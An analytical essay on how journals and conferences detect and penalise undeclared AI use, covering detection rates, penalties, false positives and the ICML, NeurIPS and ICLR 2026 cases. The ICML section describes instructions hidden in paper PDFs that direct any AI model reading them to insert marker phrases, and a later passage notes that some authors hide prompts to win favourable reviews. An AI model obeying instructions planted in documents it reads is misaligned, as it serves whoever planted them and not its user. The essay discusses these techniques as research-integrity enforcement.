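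The Chilean evidence suggests a less intrusive arrangement, in which AI providers hold the records and check them only when someone has a reason to ask. A journal that doubted a declaration could send the provider a passage and ask whether its system had produced something very similar. The provider would answer yes or no without handing over the conversation. China already requires some AI services to keep logs that would allow something like this.

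Even a yes-or-no service carries risks. A government could submit an anonymous pamphlet to find out whether its author had used a chatbot and then demand the account details. Providers would also have to keep conversations that users would rather delete. A match can also mislead, because a student who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in her own essay will get back a text nearly identical to the one she hands in.

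Editing software, such as Grammarly's Authorship feature, can record which passages of a document someone typed, pasted or generated. The writer can hold the record and decide whether to show it, which protects privacy better than a provider's log does, at least until teachers start treating a refusal as an admission of guilt. The record also shows how long the writer worked, at what hours, and every sentence they deleted. A writer can defeat it by retyping a chatbot's answer from a phone.

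Employers and universities can often see how staff and students use the AI accounts they pay for. Checking those accounts takes away less privacy than checking personal ones, because people already expect some oversight at work. But employers report wages accurately partly because they can deduct them from their taxable profit. A university has no comparable reason to tell a journal that one of its researchers hid AI use, and it gains from its researchers' publications.

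AI providers have the same problem, since customers would avoid a company known for reporting them. Honest disclosure would need someone who gains from an accurate record, as the bakery does in the Chilean system. A publisher buying a cover illustration might qualify. In the United States, copyright does not protect purely AI-generated images, so a publisher that wants exclusive rights has a reason to ask the illustrator for sketches and working files. Someone scrolling past a video has less reason to ask for evidence, much like the customer buying bread.

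Records also deter concealment only if people can't easily avoid leaving them. Suppose D and F are both 100 euros, and a provider's logs make detection almost certain. Every user of that provider then does better to declare. But a writer can run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, where nobody else keeps a log. If the weaker model costs the writer 30 euros in extra effort and q falls to 2 percent, concealment costs 34 euros on average and is again the better choice. The penalty would have to rise to 3,400 euros to prevent the switch. Logs become less effective as free models get closer to commercial ones in quality.

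### Income is a number, AI involvement is a judgement

If an employer reports paying someone $48,200, a computer can easily check whether the employee's tax return gives the same figure. A computer can't compare a chatbot log with a declaration of AI use so simply. The log might show that an author asked for three outlines, rejected two, borrowed the order of headings from the third, pasted in a finished draft for a grammar check and kept one rewritten sentence. The journal editors interviewed by Lingard and colleagues would probably disagree about whether this amounts to "substantial" AI use.

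Authors can use this vagueness the way the Ecuadorian firms used their costs. An author faced with proof of chatbot use can no longer deny it, but can still describe what the chatbot did as "language editing". The vagueness also hurts honest authors, because a suspicious editor may read sixty innocent messages as evidence of a false declaration. More records could therefore produce more false positives unless the rule specifies what the records should show.

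Tax law replaces some judgements with countable facts. A consultant who drives her car for both work and pleasure can log the kilometres instead of arguing about what the car is mainly for. A journal could similarly ask whether an AI system wrote any passage of more than 50 words in the manuscript, and a provider's records could confirm or contradict the answer. But this question would miss an outline written by AI, and so would miss papers in which the AI supplied the argument and the author wrote the sentences. A broader question could cover those papers, but the journal couldn't check the answer.

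Denmark's tax authority also fills in much of the return before the taxpayer sees it, using what employers and banks have reported. A submission system could similarly draft the declaration from a record kept by the author's editing software, then ask the author to confirm or correct it. This would remind forgetful authors and require dishonest ones to delete a true statement instead of leaving a box blank. But the draft will sometimes be wrong. A taxpayer can correct a wrong salary by producing a payslip, while an author who thinks the draft overstates the AI's role can offer only their own word.

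## How undeclared AI use is found, and how often

Few enforcers can consult an AI provider's records, so someone who doubts a declaration usually has to examine the work, how it was made, or the person who signed the declaration. Each kind of check misses some AI use, and even an accurate check adds little to the detection probability, q, if the enforcer rarely runs it or rarely acts on the result.

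### Text classifiers

A text classifier scores each text and labels it "AI" if the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. A higher threshold mislabels fewer human texts but misses more AI text.

The best tools now rarely mistake fully AI-written text for human writing, or human writing for AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict, also caught 97 percent and wrongly flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller test, in which Pangram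 and a rival, GPTZero, made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* describes a University of Chicago test in which Pangram was almost flawless but other commercial detectors performed worse.

Detection can be less reliable when AI rewrites something a person wrote. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 AI models reduce each of 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT to its key points and write it afresh. They ran Pangram 3.3.2 on 400 rewrites per model and 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram flagged only one of the human abstracts, but it labelled as fully human 6.5 percent of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Pangram has since retired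 that version, and the test was harder than most because the texts were short and their content came from people.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to test whether they would catch rewrites by newly released models. They set each detector to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. A detector trained on a company's earlier models usually caught most rewrites by its next model, but sometimes failed almost completely. One trained on Meta's older models caught only 3.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although detection had been above 99 percent for the previous model. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly all rewrites but flagged 12 percent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged fewer than 1 percent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A journal's q can therefore fall sharply when a company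 releases a new model, even if the journal and its authors change nothing.

Classifiers are least useful where a rule allows some AI help but not too much. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews with different amounts of AI involvement. Pangram caught 98.3 percent of the fully AI-written reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8 percent. But they also labelled as "AI" 3.1 and 3.4 percent, respectively, of the human reviews that AI had only polished, which many conferences allow. AI text also becomes harder to catch once someone has edited it.

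Until recently, a classifier was unlikely to catch someone who took an outline from a chatbot and wrote every sentence themselves. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its prose. The texts included short stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's ideas in 98 percent of these stories, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64 percent and Gemini 4 Argon in 30 percent. An AI-supplied argument in a scientific paper may be harder to recognise.

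Models can also often identify which company's AI wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model did better than 35 percent on texts from eight other developers. If providers ever agreed to check passages against their logs, an editor would often know which provider to ask.

An author accused on the basis of a classifier's score still has little to respond to. Reiter (2026) writes in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that rejecting a paper as AI-written on a detector's result alone is bad practice, and that people check every such case.

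### Image classifiers, watermarks and signed metadata

Image classifiers look for statistical traces that generators leave in the pixels. Compressing or resizing a picture can weaken those traces. New generators may leave different ones, so the classifiers need regular retraining. A high score suggests that AI was involved but gives little indication of how. Someone may have generated the whole scene or only used AI to remove a lamp post, and a rule may require a declaration for only one of these.

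A watermark is stronger evidence of AI use, because a camera or a human illustrator is very unlikely to produce the same hidden pattern by accident, but its absence shows very little. If 60 percent of the AI pictures on a site come from tools that add watermarks, and the site can still read the mark in 80 percent of those, it can identify 48 percent of the AI pictures. The share will be lower for people who are trying to hide AI use, because they can choose a tool that adds no mark.

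Signed metadata can contain more detail, such as which program made the file and what someone later changed. A camera can also sign a photograph as it takes it, which gives an honest photographer some evidence for answering "no AI". But the metadata is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the picture to a site that removes it. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the metadata is true. For example, someone can use a camera that signs its files to photograph an AI picture on a screen.

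### Version histories

Many writing programs save earlier versions of a document. Versions that grow over several weeks, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, support an author's claim to have written the text themselves. A single paste of 3,000 finished words is a reason to ask where the text came from, although the author may have drafted it in another program.

Version histories, like the records that editing software keeps, can't expose a retyped chatbot answer. They also raise q very little while sharing them is voluntary, because people who have hidden AI use are unlikely to share theirs. They mainly help honest authors answer an accusation.

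### Planted markers at ICML 2026

The most informative case so far comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026. The case concerns its 17,886 reviewers, whose reports help decide which papers the conference accepts.

ICML had two policies on AI in reviewing. The stricter one banned AI at every stage, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spell-checkers. The permissive one let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred or said they would accept either. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that everyone under the ban had chosen it or said they would accept it. These reviewers had, in effect, pledged not to use AI.

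Some reviewers had a reason to accept the ban even if they liked working with AI. Authors could insist that only reviewers under the ban review their paper, but authors who also served as reviewers then had to be willing to follow the ban themselves.

The organisers hid instructions in the PDF of each paper that told an AI model to include two phrases in any review it wrote. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to an AI model and copied from its answer. A person then checked each case, partly to rule out reviewers who were just pointing out the hidden instructions. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

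ICML found undeclared AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference. Of these reviewers, 51 had used AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted the 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers.

### Three measures of the same rule-breaking

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference and ran Pangram on a sample of reviews. The results imply far more AI use than the markers detected.

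| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram judged human-written | 52.2% | 37.0% |

The markers expose only reviewers who upload the paper and leave both phrases in their review, so they don't catch a reviewer who pastes rough notes into a chatbot and asks for better English. Pangram can detect AI wording however it got there, but it misses a reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a proof and then wrote the review unaided. The survey covers every kind of use, but only if people remember and admit it.

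Pangram judged 47.8 percent of reviews under the ban to be AI-generated or mixed, but only 22.5 percent of reviewers admitted using AI in an anonymous survey. If everyone had answered honestly, the survey should have given the highest figure. False flags probably explain little of the gap, since Pangram almost never flags text that a person wrote alone. Some reviewers may have used a writing tool without realising that it ran on a language model, and the ban partly excused such use. But many probably hid their AI use or didn't answer the survey. The survey also excluded the reviewers ICML had caught.

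Under the permissive policy, reviewers were free to upload papers, and nine in ten said they had used AI, yet the planted phrases appeared in only 2.9 percent of reviews. Most models had followed the hidden instructions over 80 percent of the time in tests before the deadline, so the low rate came mainly from most reviewers not using AI in a way the markers could detect. Across both policies, 73.8 percent of the AI users said they had polished their own text with it, and 66.5 percent said they had used it to understand the paper.

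The ban reduced AI use. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who would accept either one. Pangram classified 48.2 percent of the reviews by those under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent for the others. The ban thus changed about one review in eight, even though ICML could enforce it only weakly. Among reviewers who used no AI and explained why, 61.7 percent said they were following the policy, which fits the earlier evidence that many people dislike breaking a promise even when nobody is likely to notice.

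### Estimating q at ICML

Based on the survey, ICML caught an estimated 20 percent of violators. Kim and colleagues report that 63.0 percent of the 17,886 reviewers, or about 11,270 people, were under the ban. If 22.5 percent of them used AI, as in the survey, there were about 2,540 violators, of whom ICML caught 506.

Because the survey left out the people ICML had caught, its 22.5 percent figure applies to the other 10,760 or so. That gives about 2,420 undetected violators and 2,930 in total, so q was about 17 percent.

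This figure is probably too high. Only 1,311 reviewers, about 7 percent, answered the survey, and those who had broken the rule may have been less willing to respond or admit it. If the true share of violators among those not caught was twice as large, q was about 9 percent. The survey also overrepresented ICML's most highly rated reviewers, but adjusting for this raises the share who admitted AI use only to 23.3 percent. Another 124 reviewers couldn't say which policy they had been under.

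The calculation also counts people, whereas q refers to a single act of concealment. Reviewers under the ban wrote an average of 4.7 reviews each. If all 2,930 violators used AI in every review, ICML caught 795 of about 13,800 AI-assisted reviews, or 6 percent. If Pangram is right that 47.8 percent of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained AI text, ICML caught about 3 percent.

The difference matters because, by the earlier formula, F has to be about 5 times D when q is 17 percent, but 32 times D when q is 3 percent.

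### Why reviewers broke the rule

Kim and colleagues asked AI users under both policies whether any of their use might have been inappropriate, and 527 replied. Those who thought some of it had been, or weren't sure, often blamed having too many papers to review and too little time. Some said this had led them to "rely more heavily on LLM assistance than intended". Others hadn't known which uses were acceptable, though this is a better excuse under the permissive policy than under a complete ban. Respondents also often felt that some of their AI use had become a problem because it influenced their judgement and made the review feel less like their own.

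Many violators may have seen little harm in what they did. About three quarters of all reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and about as many said it improved their reviews. A reviewer who believes that authors are getting a better report will probably feel less guilty about breaking the pledge, which lowers L, the personal cost of lying.

When the organisers announced the two policies in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), they cited a small survey suggesting that violations would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". They also recognised that allowing polishing would rule out some detection tools. A classifier can help enforce a complete ban, but where polishing is allowed, AI wording in a review may be legitimate.

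### Asking authors about their own papers

An editor can also test whether authors understand what they submitted. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried this with ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the trial.

Shah invited the authors to talk about their work before it went any further. One withdrew the paper, one said they were too busy, and one made an appointment but didn't turn up. He discussed the other seven papers with their authors. He first asked basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant, then asked about technical details and the design of the experiments.

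Only one author answered every question. Three could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. The remaining three, each the sole author of their paper, couldn't answer even the basic questions, and one couldn't find where the paper supported the main results claimed in its abstract. Two of these three later sent written answers, which Pangram labelled "100% AI".

TMLR rejected all ten papers. The author who had answered everything had made a serious error and acknowledged it, and TMLR allowed them to correct it and resubmit.

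The trial can't show how common such authors are, because Shah informally chose a few papers from a pile that editors already considered poor. It also didn't test whether AI had written the papers. An author who has a chatbot write a paper can pass the interview by studying it carefully, and an author who wrote every word themselves two years ago may have forgotten the details. An interview is therefore an indirect check on a declaration. If an author who declared no AI use can't explain their own abstract, an editor has good reason to investigate further, but the author might have copied the work from another person rather than from AI.

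Shah cares more about whether the person who signed the paper can answer for it than about who wrote the sentences, and he used AI himself to get through the submissions. An interview is a suitable test for a journal that shares this view.

Interviews take a lot of time. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or nearly three hours each. At that pace, interviews for just 5 percent of ICML's submissions would take about 3,500 hours.

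Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, tried to automate the process. Their system, on which Shah also worked, reads a paper and the author's account of what they contributed, writes questions about it and grades the answers. Each of 31 researchers took one test on their own paper and one on somebody else's. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the others. A randomly chosen score on an author's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on somebody else's about 90 percent of the time.

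One participant had asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored only 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper after five minutes' preparation, almost as much as on their own. Three participants did worse on their own papers than on the unfamiliar ones. Payan and colleagues put the best false-positive rate, the share of genuine authors who would fail, at around 20 percent. They blame much of this on rigid grading and say a low score alone shouldn't count as proof that an author broke a rule.

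### What q looks like in different media

For text, q now depends more on whether anyone checks than on how good the detectors are. If a journal ran a current classifier on every submission and acted on every flag, q could exceed 90 percent for text written entirely by AI, but might be only 20 percent for abstracts rewritten by a model the classifier handles badly. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, came close to this policy in 2026 when it screened every paper in one of its tracks. If a journal collects declarations but checks none of them, q is near zero unless a reader complains.

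Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy in the United States. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. In 2025, the detector GPTZero still flagged at least one essay from 56 percent of applicants as mainly AI-written. It flagged almost none from the three years before ChatGPT could have had an effect, so few of the 2025 flags are likely to be mistakes. The admissions office didn't screen essays for AI or investigate violations, so applicants faced almost no chance of a formal penalty.

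AI use still seems to have hurt applicants' chances. In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the typical AI user's chance of admission was about 3.5 percentage points lower than that of a similar applicant who hadn't used it. Admissions staff could often sense AI writing. Given an AI essay and a human one, they would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70 percent of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and this pattern held after Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality and for whether AI had actually written them. This informal penalty therefore falls partly on honest applicants whose writing looks like a chatbot's, and they never find out they were suspected.

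For pictures and videos, a single average would hide how much q varies. It can be close to 100 percent if a tool writes durable marks into its output and the platform looks for them. But people who want to conceal AI use can choose a tool that leaves no marks, so q may be very low for them even on a platform where it is high for careless users.

### What happens when people know how a check works

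ICML's markers were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that they were easy to get around. The markers still caught 506 reviewers, presumably people who hadn't heard about them or didn't bother to avoid them. Some respondents to the later survey called the method "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could both avoid it. A conference that used the same markers next year would probably have a lower q.

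Publicity can also make people more honest by convincing them that somebody is checking. But honesty and evasion both reduce the number of people caught. If ICML found 200 marked reviews next year instead of 795, it couldn't tell from that number whether reviewers had stopped using AI or were hiding it more carefully. It would need another measure, such as a classifier run on a random sample of reviews.

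How much an enforcer loses by explaining a check depends on how people can prepare for it. An author who knows which classifier a journal uses can test the paper on it before submitting. Knowing that a journal audits one in 20 declarations at random is much less useful, because authors can't tell whether theirs will be picked. An author who expects an interview can prepare by studying the paper, which is what an editor worried about accountability wants, but that author can then pass the interview despite having lied about using AI.

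## Penalties for false declarations and the risk to honest reporters

The textbook answer to a low q, such as the one estimated for ICML, is a very large F, because announcing a harsher penalty takes fewer resources than running more checks. But such a penalty is hard to impose and threatens people who have told the truth.

### Limits on large penalties

People cannot pay fines larger than their wealth. Polinsky and Shavell (1991) show in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* that when some people are richer than others, the best fine is generally less than the wealth of the richest and may be less than the wealth of most people.

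Journals and platforms reject the work, close the account or ban the person, but seldom impose fines. The same penalty can harm some people much more than others. A doctoral student who needs one more paper to graduate may lose a year. Someone who submitted a dozen chatbot-written papers still has eleven under review after one is rejected, and a seller who can open a new account the same afternoon loses almost nothing. If D is 100 euros and an author can lose at most another 2,000, the author is better off being honest only if q is at least 4.8 percent, however severe the announced penalty is.

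Enforcers may also hesitate to impose a harsh penalty. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, studied a legal system that convicts only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. The chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so the largest possible fine can encourage offences.

Editors could react in the same way. Suppose a journal's checks detect 20 percent of concealed AI use. If the penalty is a rejection that costs the author 1,000 euros, editors act on three in four detected cases, and q is 15 percent. If the penalty is a ten-year ban that costs 5,000 euros, they act on one in twenty, and q is 1 percent. With D at 100 euros, concealment costs an average of 165 euros under the first rule and 51 under the second, so the harsher penalty makes hiding AI use cheaper than declaring it.

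Polinsky and Shavell's *The Fairness of Sanctions* adds people's sense of fairness to the standard enforcement model and finds that the best sanction is generally not extreme, because people would see extreme sanctions as unfair. The best probability of detection, q, may be higher than in the standard model to make up for the milder sanction, though it can also be lower.

The harm from undeclared AI use varies widely. An unlabelled synthetic picture of a flood can make people flee their homes, while failing to mention that a chatbot corrected the English in a sound chemistry paper may harm nobody. If both bring a lifetime ban, few editors will want to apply it to the chemist. A uniform penalty also gives an author who has already hidden some language editing no reason to avoid worse violations. Andreoni likewise concludes that fines should rise with the severity of the offence.

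### When a truthful "no" is risky

An enforcer will punish some honest people. Let e be the chance that someone who truthfully answers "no AI" receives a penalty anyway. Under a pledge of non-use, an author who keeps the promise faces a risk of e and one who breaks it faces a risk of q, so only the difference, q − e, deters anyone from breaking it.

Suppose an accusation costs an author 1,000 euros, and an author who breaks the pledge has a 20 percent chance (q) of being accused. If an honest author's chance of being accused (e) is zero, breaking the pledge adds 200 euros to the author's expected losses. If e is 5 percent, it adds only 150, because an honest author already expects to lose 50. Raising the penalty to 1,333 euros restores the 200-euro difference, but honest authors then lose an average of 67 euros each.

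Under a duty to declare, false positives also put a ceiling on F. Someone who used no AI can avoid suspicion by falsely claiming to have used it, which costs them D. A truthful "no" is the better choice only if D ≥ e(D + F). AI users, as before, declare only if F is at least D(1 − q)/q. A penalty that keeps both groups honest therefore has to satisfy

D(1 − q)/q ≤ F ≤ D(1 − e)/e.

If D is 100 euros, q is 10 percent and e is 1 percent, any penalty from 900 to 9,900 euros works. If q falls to 2 percent, the minimum rises to 4,900 euros while the maximum stays at 9,900. If q falls below e, no penalty works for both groups. A dislike of lying widens the range, since a false "yes" is also a lie.

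Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce many wrong accusations if most people are honest. Suppose 10,000 people declare "no AI" and 10 percent of these declarations are false. A detector that catches 80 percent of the 1,000 false declarations makes 800 correct accusations. If it flags 0.1 percent of the 9,000 honest declarations, it makes 9 wrong accusations, about 1 percent of all its accusations. If it flags 2 percent, it makes 180 wrong accusations, about 18 percent of the total.

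| Honest declarations flagged | If 10% of declarations are false | If 1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 right, 9 wrong (1% wrong) | 80 right, 10 wrong (11% wrong) |
| 2% | 800 right, 180 wrong (18% wrong) | 80 right, 198 wrong (71% wrong) |

The right-hand column shows what happens if a rule leads nine in ten liars to stop. The detector works as well as before, but a much larger share of the people it flags are innocent. An enforcer that has made people more honest therefore needs stronger evidence before punishing anyone.

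Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) make the same point about conferences in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*. They want organisers to decide, before seeing any cases, how many false accusations they will tolerate.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available AI detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share of these human texts flagged as AI ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the detector. Professional editors had also revised each manuscript, and their changes raised one detector's error rate from 25 to 32 percent and lowered another's from 17 to 8 percent. Paying a human editor could therefore raise or lower an author's risk of being falsely flagged, depending on which detector a journal uses.

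Park and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero, which do much better on unaided human writing. Isley and colleagues also found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than American ones, a bias that Liang and colleagues reported in older detectors in 2023.

The greater danger is to people who used AI only in ways the rule allows. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, and neither flagged any. After Google's Gemini 3 Flash had refined the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. They use the refined abstracts to represent the language help that many rules permit, but their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. So e can be close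 to zero for honest authors who used no AI and much higher for those who used it for permitted polishing.

Enforcers can also cast suspicion on honest people without using a detector. NeurIPS, like ICML, hid instructions to AI models in the papers it sent to reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that a reviewer named Auer, who sometimes converts papers into Word documents, saw the instructions in one paper and initially rejected it because he thought its authors had put them there. He changed his mind after finding similar instructions in a second paper. His suspicion was understandable, because some authors do hide prompts in their papers to get favourable reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, says it treats this as attempted collusion.

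### The NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of mainly reporting new results. In 2026, authors submitting to this track could use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper itself, using AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Every author had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had not broken this rule.

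The track's chairs then ran Pangram on all the submissions. Pangram divides a paper into sections of about 250 to 350 words, called windows, and flags each window that it classifies as probably containing AI text. A paper's score is the share of windows flagged. According to NeurIPS (2026), 273 of 969 papers scored 100 percent. Those papers may still include human text, because a flagged window can contain both.

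The chairs ran several tests before acting on the scores. They first checked papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble many position papers. None of the 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, scored 50 percent or more. That makes an error rate much above 2 percent unlikely for unaided writing of this kind.

The chairs then addressed the possibility that a few AI sentences could get a whole window flagged. Smaller windows locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. On ten position papers the chairs had generated with ChatGPT, the average score was 100 percent with the normal windows, 91 percent with windows of about 100 words and 62 percent with windows of about 50. They chose the 100-word windows, which reduced the share of submissions scoring at least 90 percent from 42.7 to 12.7 percent.

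In the last test, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in ways that the rule allowed, might allow or clearly forbade. Pangram flagged none of the permissible edits, even substantial ones, but it did flag clearly forbidden uses, such as passages that the model had written from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage in which AI had written the last 20 percent or less.

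The chairs rejected 178 papers and asked the authors of another 123 for evidence that people had done the substantial work.

| Pangram score | Other conditions | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several suspicious solo submissions, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
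| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

A paper could therefore score up to 80 percent without consequences if its author had declared some AI use, but only up to 50 percent if the author had declared none. With the 100-word windows, about 605 submissions (62.3 percent) scored at least 50 percent, but only 301 faced any action. About 300 high-scoring papers therefore went ahead, presumably because their authors had declared some AI use.

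There is a good argument for setting a lower threshold for authors who declare no AI use than for those who declare some. A score of 60 percent could fit an author who says that AI copy-edited the paper, but it's hard to reconcile with a claim that no AI was involved. The lower threshold also penalises a false "no", which gives authors who used AI a reason to declare it.

But it mainly encourages authors to declare only a little AI use. An author who says that a chatbot drafted two sections has admitted breaking the rule, while one who writes "AI was used for copy-editing" appears to comply and gets the higher threshold. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) calls this kind of answer "strategic vagueness" because it satisfies a disclosure requirement while leaving the author free to interpret it later.

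Authors who used no AI have a similar incentive to claim a little copy-editing, because it can protect them against a false positive and has almost no downside on a track that allows it. The FAccT test suggests that they have little to fear from a truthful "no", but frightened authors may not believe that. If everyone declares copy-editing, the chairs can no longer learn anything from the answer. None of this could have affected the 2026 declarations, because the chairs announced the thresholds after authors had submitted, but authors in later years will know about them.

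Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, who oppose this kind of enforcement, argue in general terms that a detector estimates whether AI wrote a text, while the enforcer needs to know whether the author broke a rule. Someone who wrote every argument and had AI restructure the sentences may get the same score as someone who had AI write the whole paper. Because an accused author can't answer a score with no other evidence behind it, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would first ask the author for clarification, demand stronger evidence at each further step, and never impose a serious sanction on a detector report alone.

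The track met this standard only in part. The 123 authors whom the chairs asked for evidence could respond, but the other 178 papers normally had no appeal, and the chairs rejected 77 of those on the score alone. For 79 others, the additional evidence was an author's other submissions. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a detector that misreads someone's style in one paper will probably misread it in the next. Using it could also hurt co-authors who did not work on the other papers.

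To appeal, authors had to provide a version history showing the paper before and after AI edited it, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. They had until 15 June, less than two weeks after the announcement. The rule they had agreed to did not require them to keep such a history, so an honest author who had saved over old drafts could struggle to comply, although the chairs said they would consider equivalent evidence.

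The chairs accept that some authors use AI extensively but responsibly, and that these authors often can't be told apart from those who break the rule. They argue that these authors should carry the burden of proof, because otherwise unpaid reviewers have to work out whether anyone has checked the text. They also say that too many papers were involved for them to rely on declarations, and that they chose thresholds meant to keep false positives low.

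Their evidence is strong for papers that people wrote without AI, and the same version of Pangram made almost no mistakes on human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. There is much less evidence on permitted editing. A detector that makes no mistakes on ten passages could still have a true error rate as high as 26 percent. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 3.1 percent of human reviews that AI had polished, and Karr and colleagues' figure of 64 percent shows how much the result depends on the instructions given to the AI.

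These differences greatly affect how many honest authors are accused. Suppose 300 of the track's papers had received only permitted polishing. If the procedure wrongly singled out 3 percent of them, nine of the 301 papers it targeted would be wrongly accused. At 26 percent, 78 would be. The true figure may well be near the lower end, because in most cases the chairs required at least 80 percent of a paper's windows to be flagged. A test on several hundred edited papers, with different models and prompts, would have estimated the error rate far better than one on ten passages.

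### Punishing the lie or the AI use

An enforcer can punish people for using AI or for lying about it, and the two penalties have opposite effects on declarations. Let P be a penalty for AI use that applies whether the person admits it or somebody discovers it. Declaring then costs D + P, while concealment costs q(D + P + F) on average. Honesty pays only if

F ≥ (D + P)(1 − q)/q.

If D is 100 euros, q is 10 percent and P is zero, F has to be at least 900 euros. If the enforcer raises P, the penalty for AI use, to 200 euros, F has to be at least 2,700 euros. At this q, each euro added to the penalty for AI use requires adding nine euros to the penalty for lying about it.

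ICML penalised reviewers for using AI in breach of its ban. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. Such a penalty suits an organiser whose main aim is to reduce AI use, and the ban did reduce it. But it also gives people who break the ban a reason to hide it. A reviewer who regretted pasting a paper into a chatbot had little reason to say so, since an admission would establish the AI use that ICML punished.

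The penalty also varied for reasons unrelated to the offence. ICML requires many authors to provide a reviewer for their submission, and it rejected the papers tied to 398 of the 506 reviewers it caught. The other 108 weren't reviewing on behalf of an active submission, so ICML removed their AI-assisted reviews but didn't reject any papers. Co-authors of the rejected papers may have been punished for something they didn't know about.

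ICLR's 2026 rule let authors use AI for almost anything, including drafting sections and generating research ideas, but required them to declare it in the paper and on the submission form. In November 2025, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undeclared AI use. Authors who declared the same use faced no penalty, so the rule gave AI users a reason to declare.

In practice, ICLR mostly punished careless work. It used detectors to pick out papers for closer inspection, but acted only when the senior reviewers responsible for a paper found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to publications that don't exist. ICLR (2026) reports that software checked the references in the submissions and that at least three people reviewed each paper with a suspicious one. They found that the software had wrongly flagged some real references, such as foreign-language papers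 whose titles the authors had translated. ICLR rejected every paper with confirmed invented references and let the authors appeal.

This procedure protects honest authors well, because they can prove that a reference exists much more easily than they can prove that they wrote a sentence. But it does little to encourage declarations. ICLR describes no exception for authors who had declared their AI use, so they could still be penalized for an invented reference, while an author who hid their AI use and checked every reference faced little risk.

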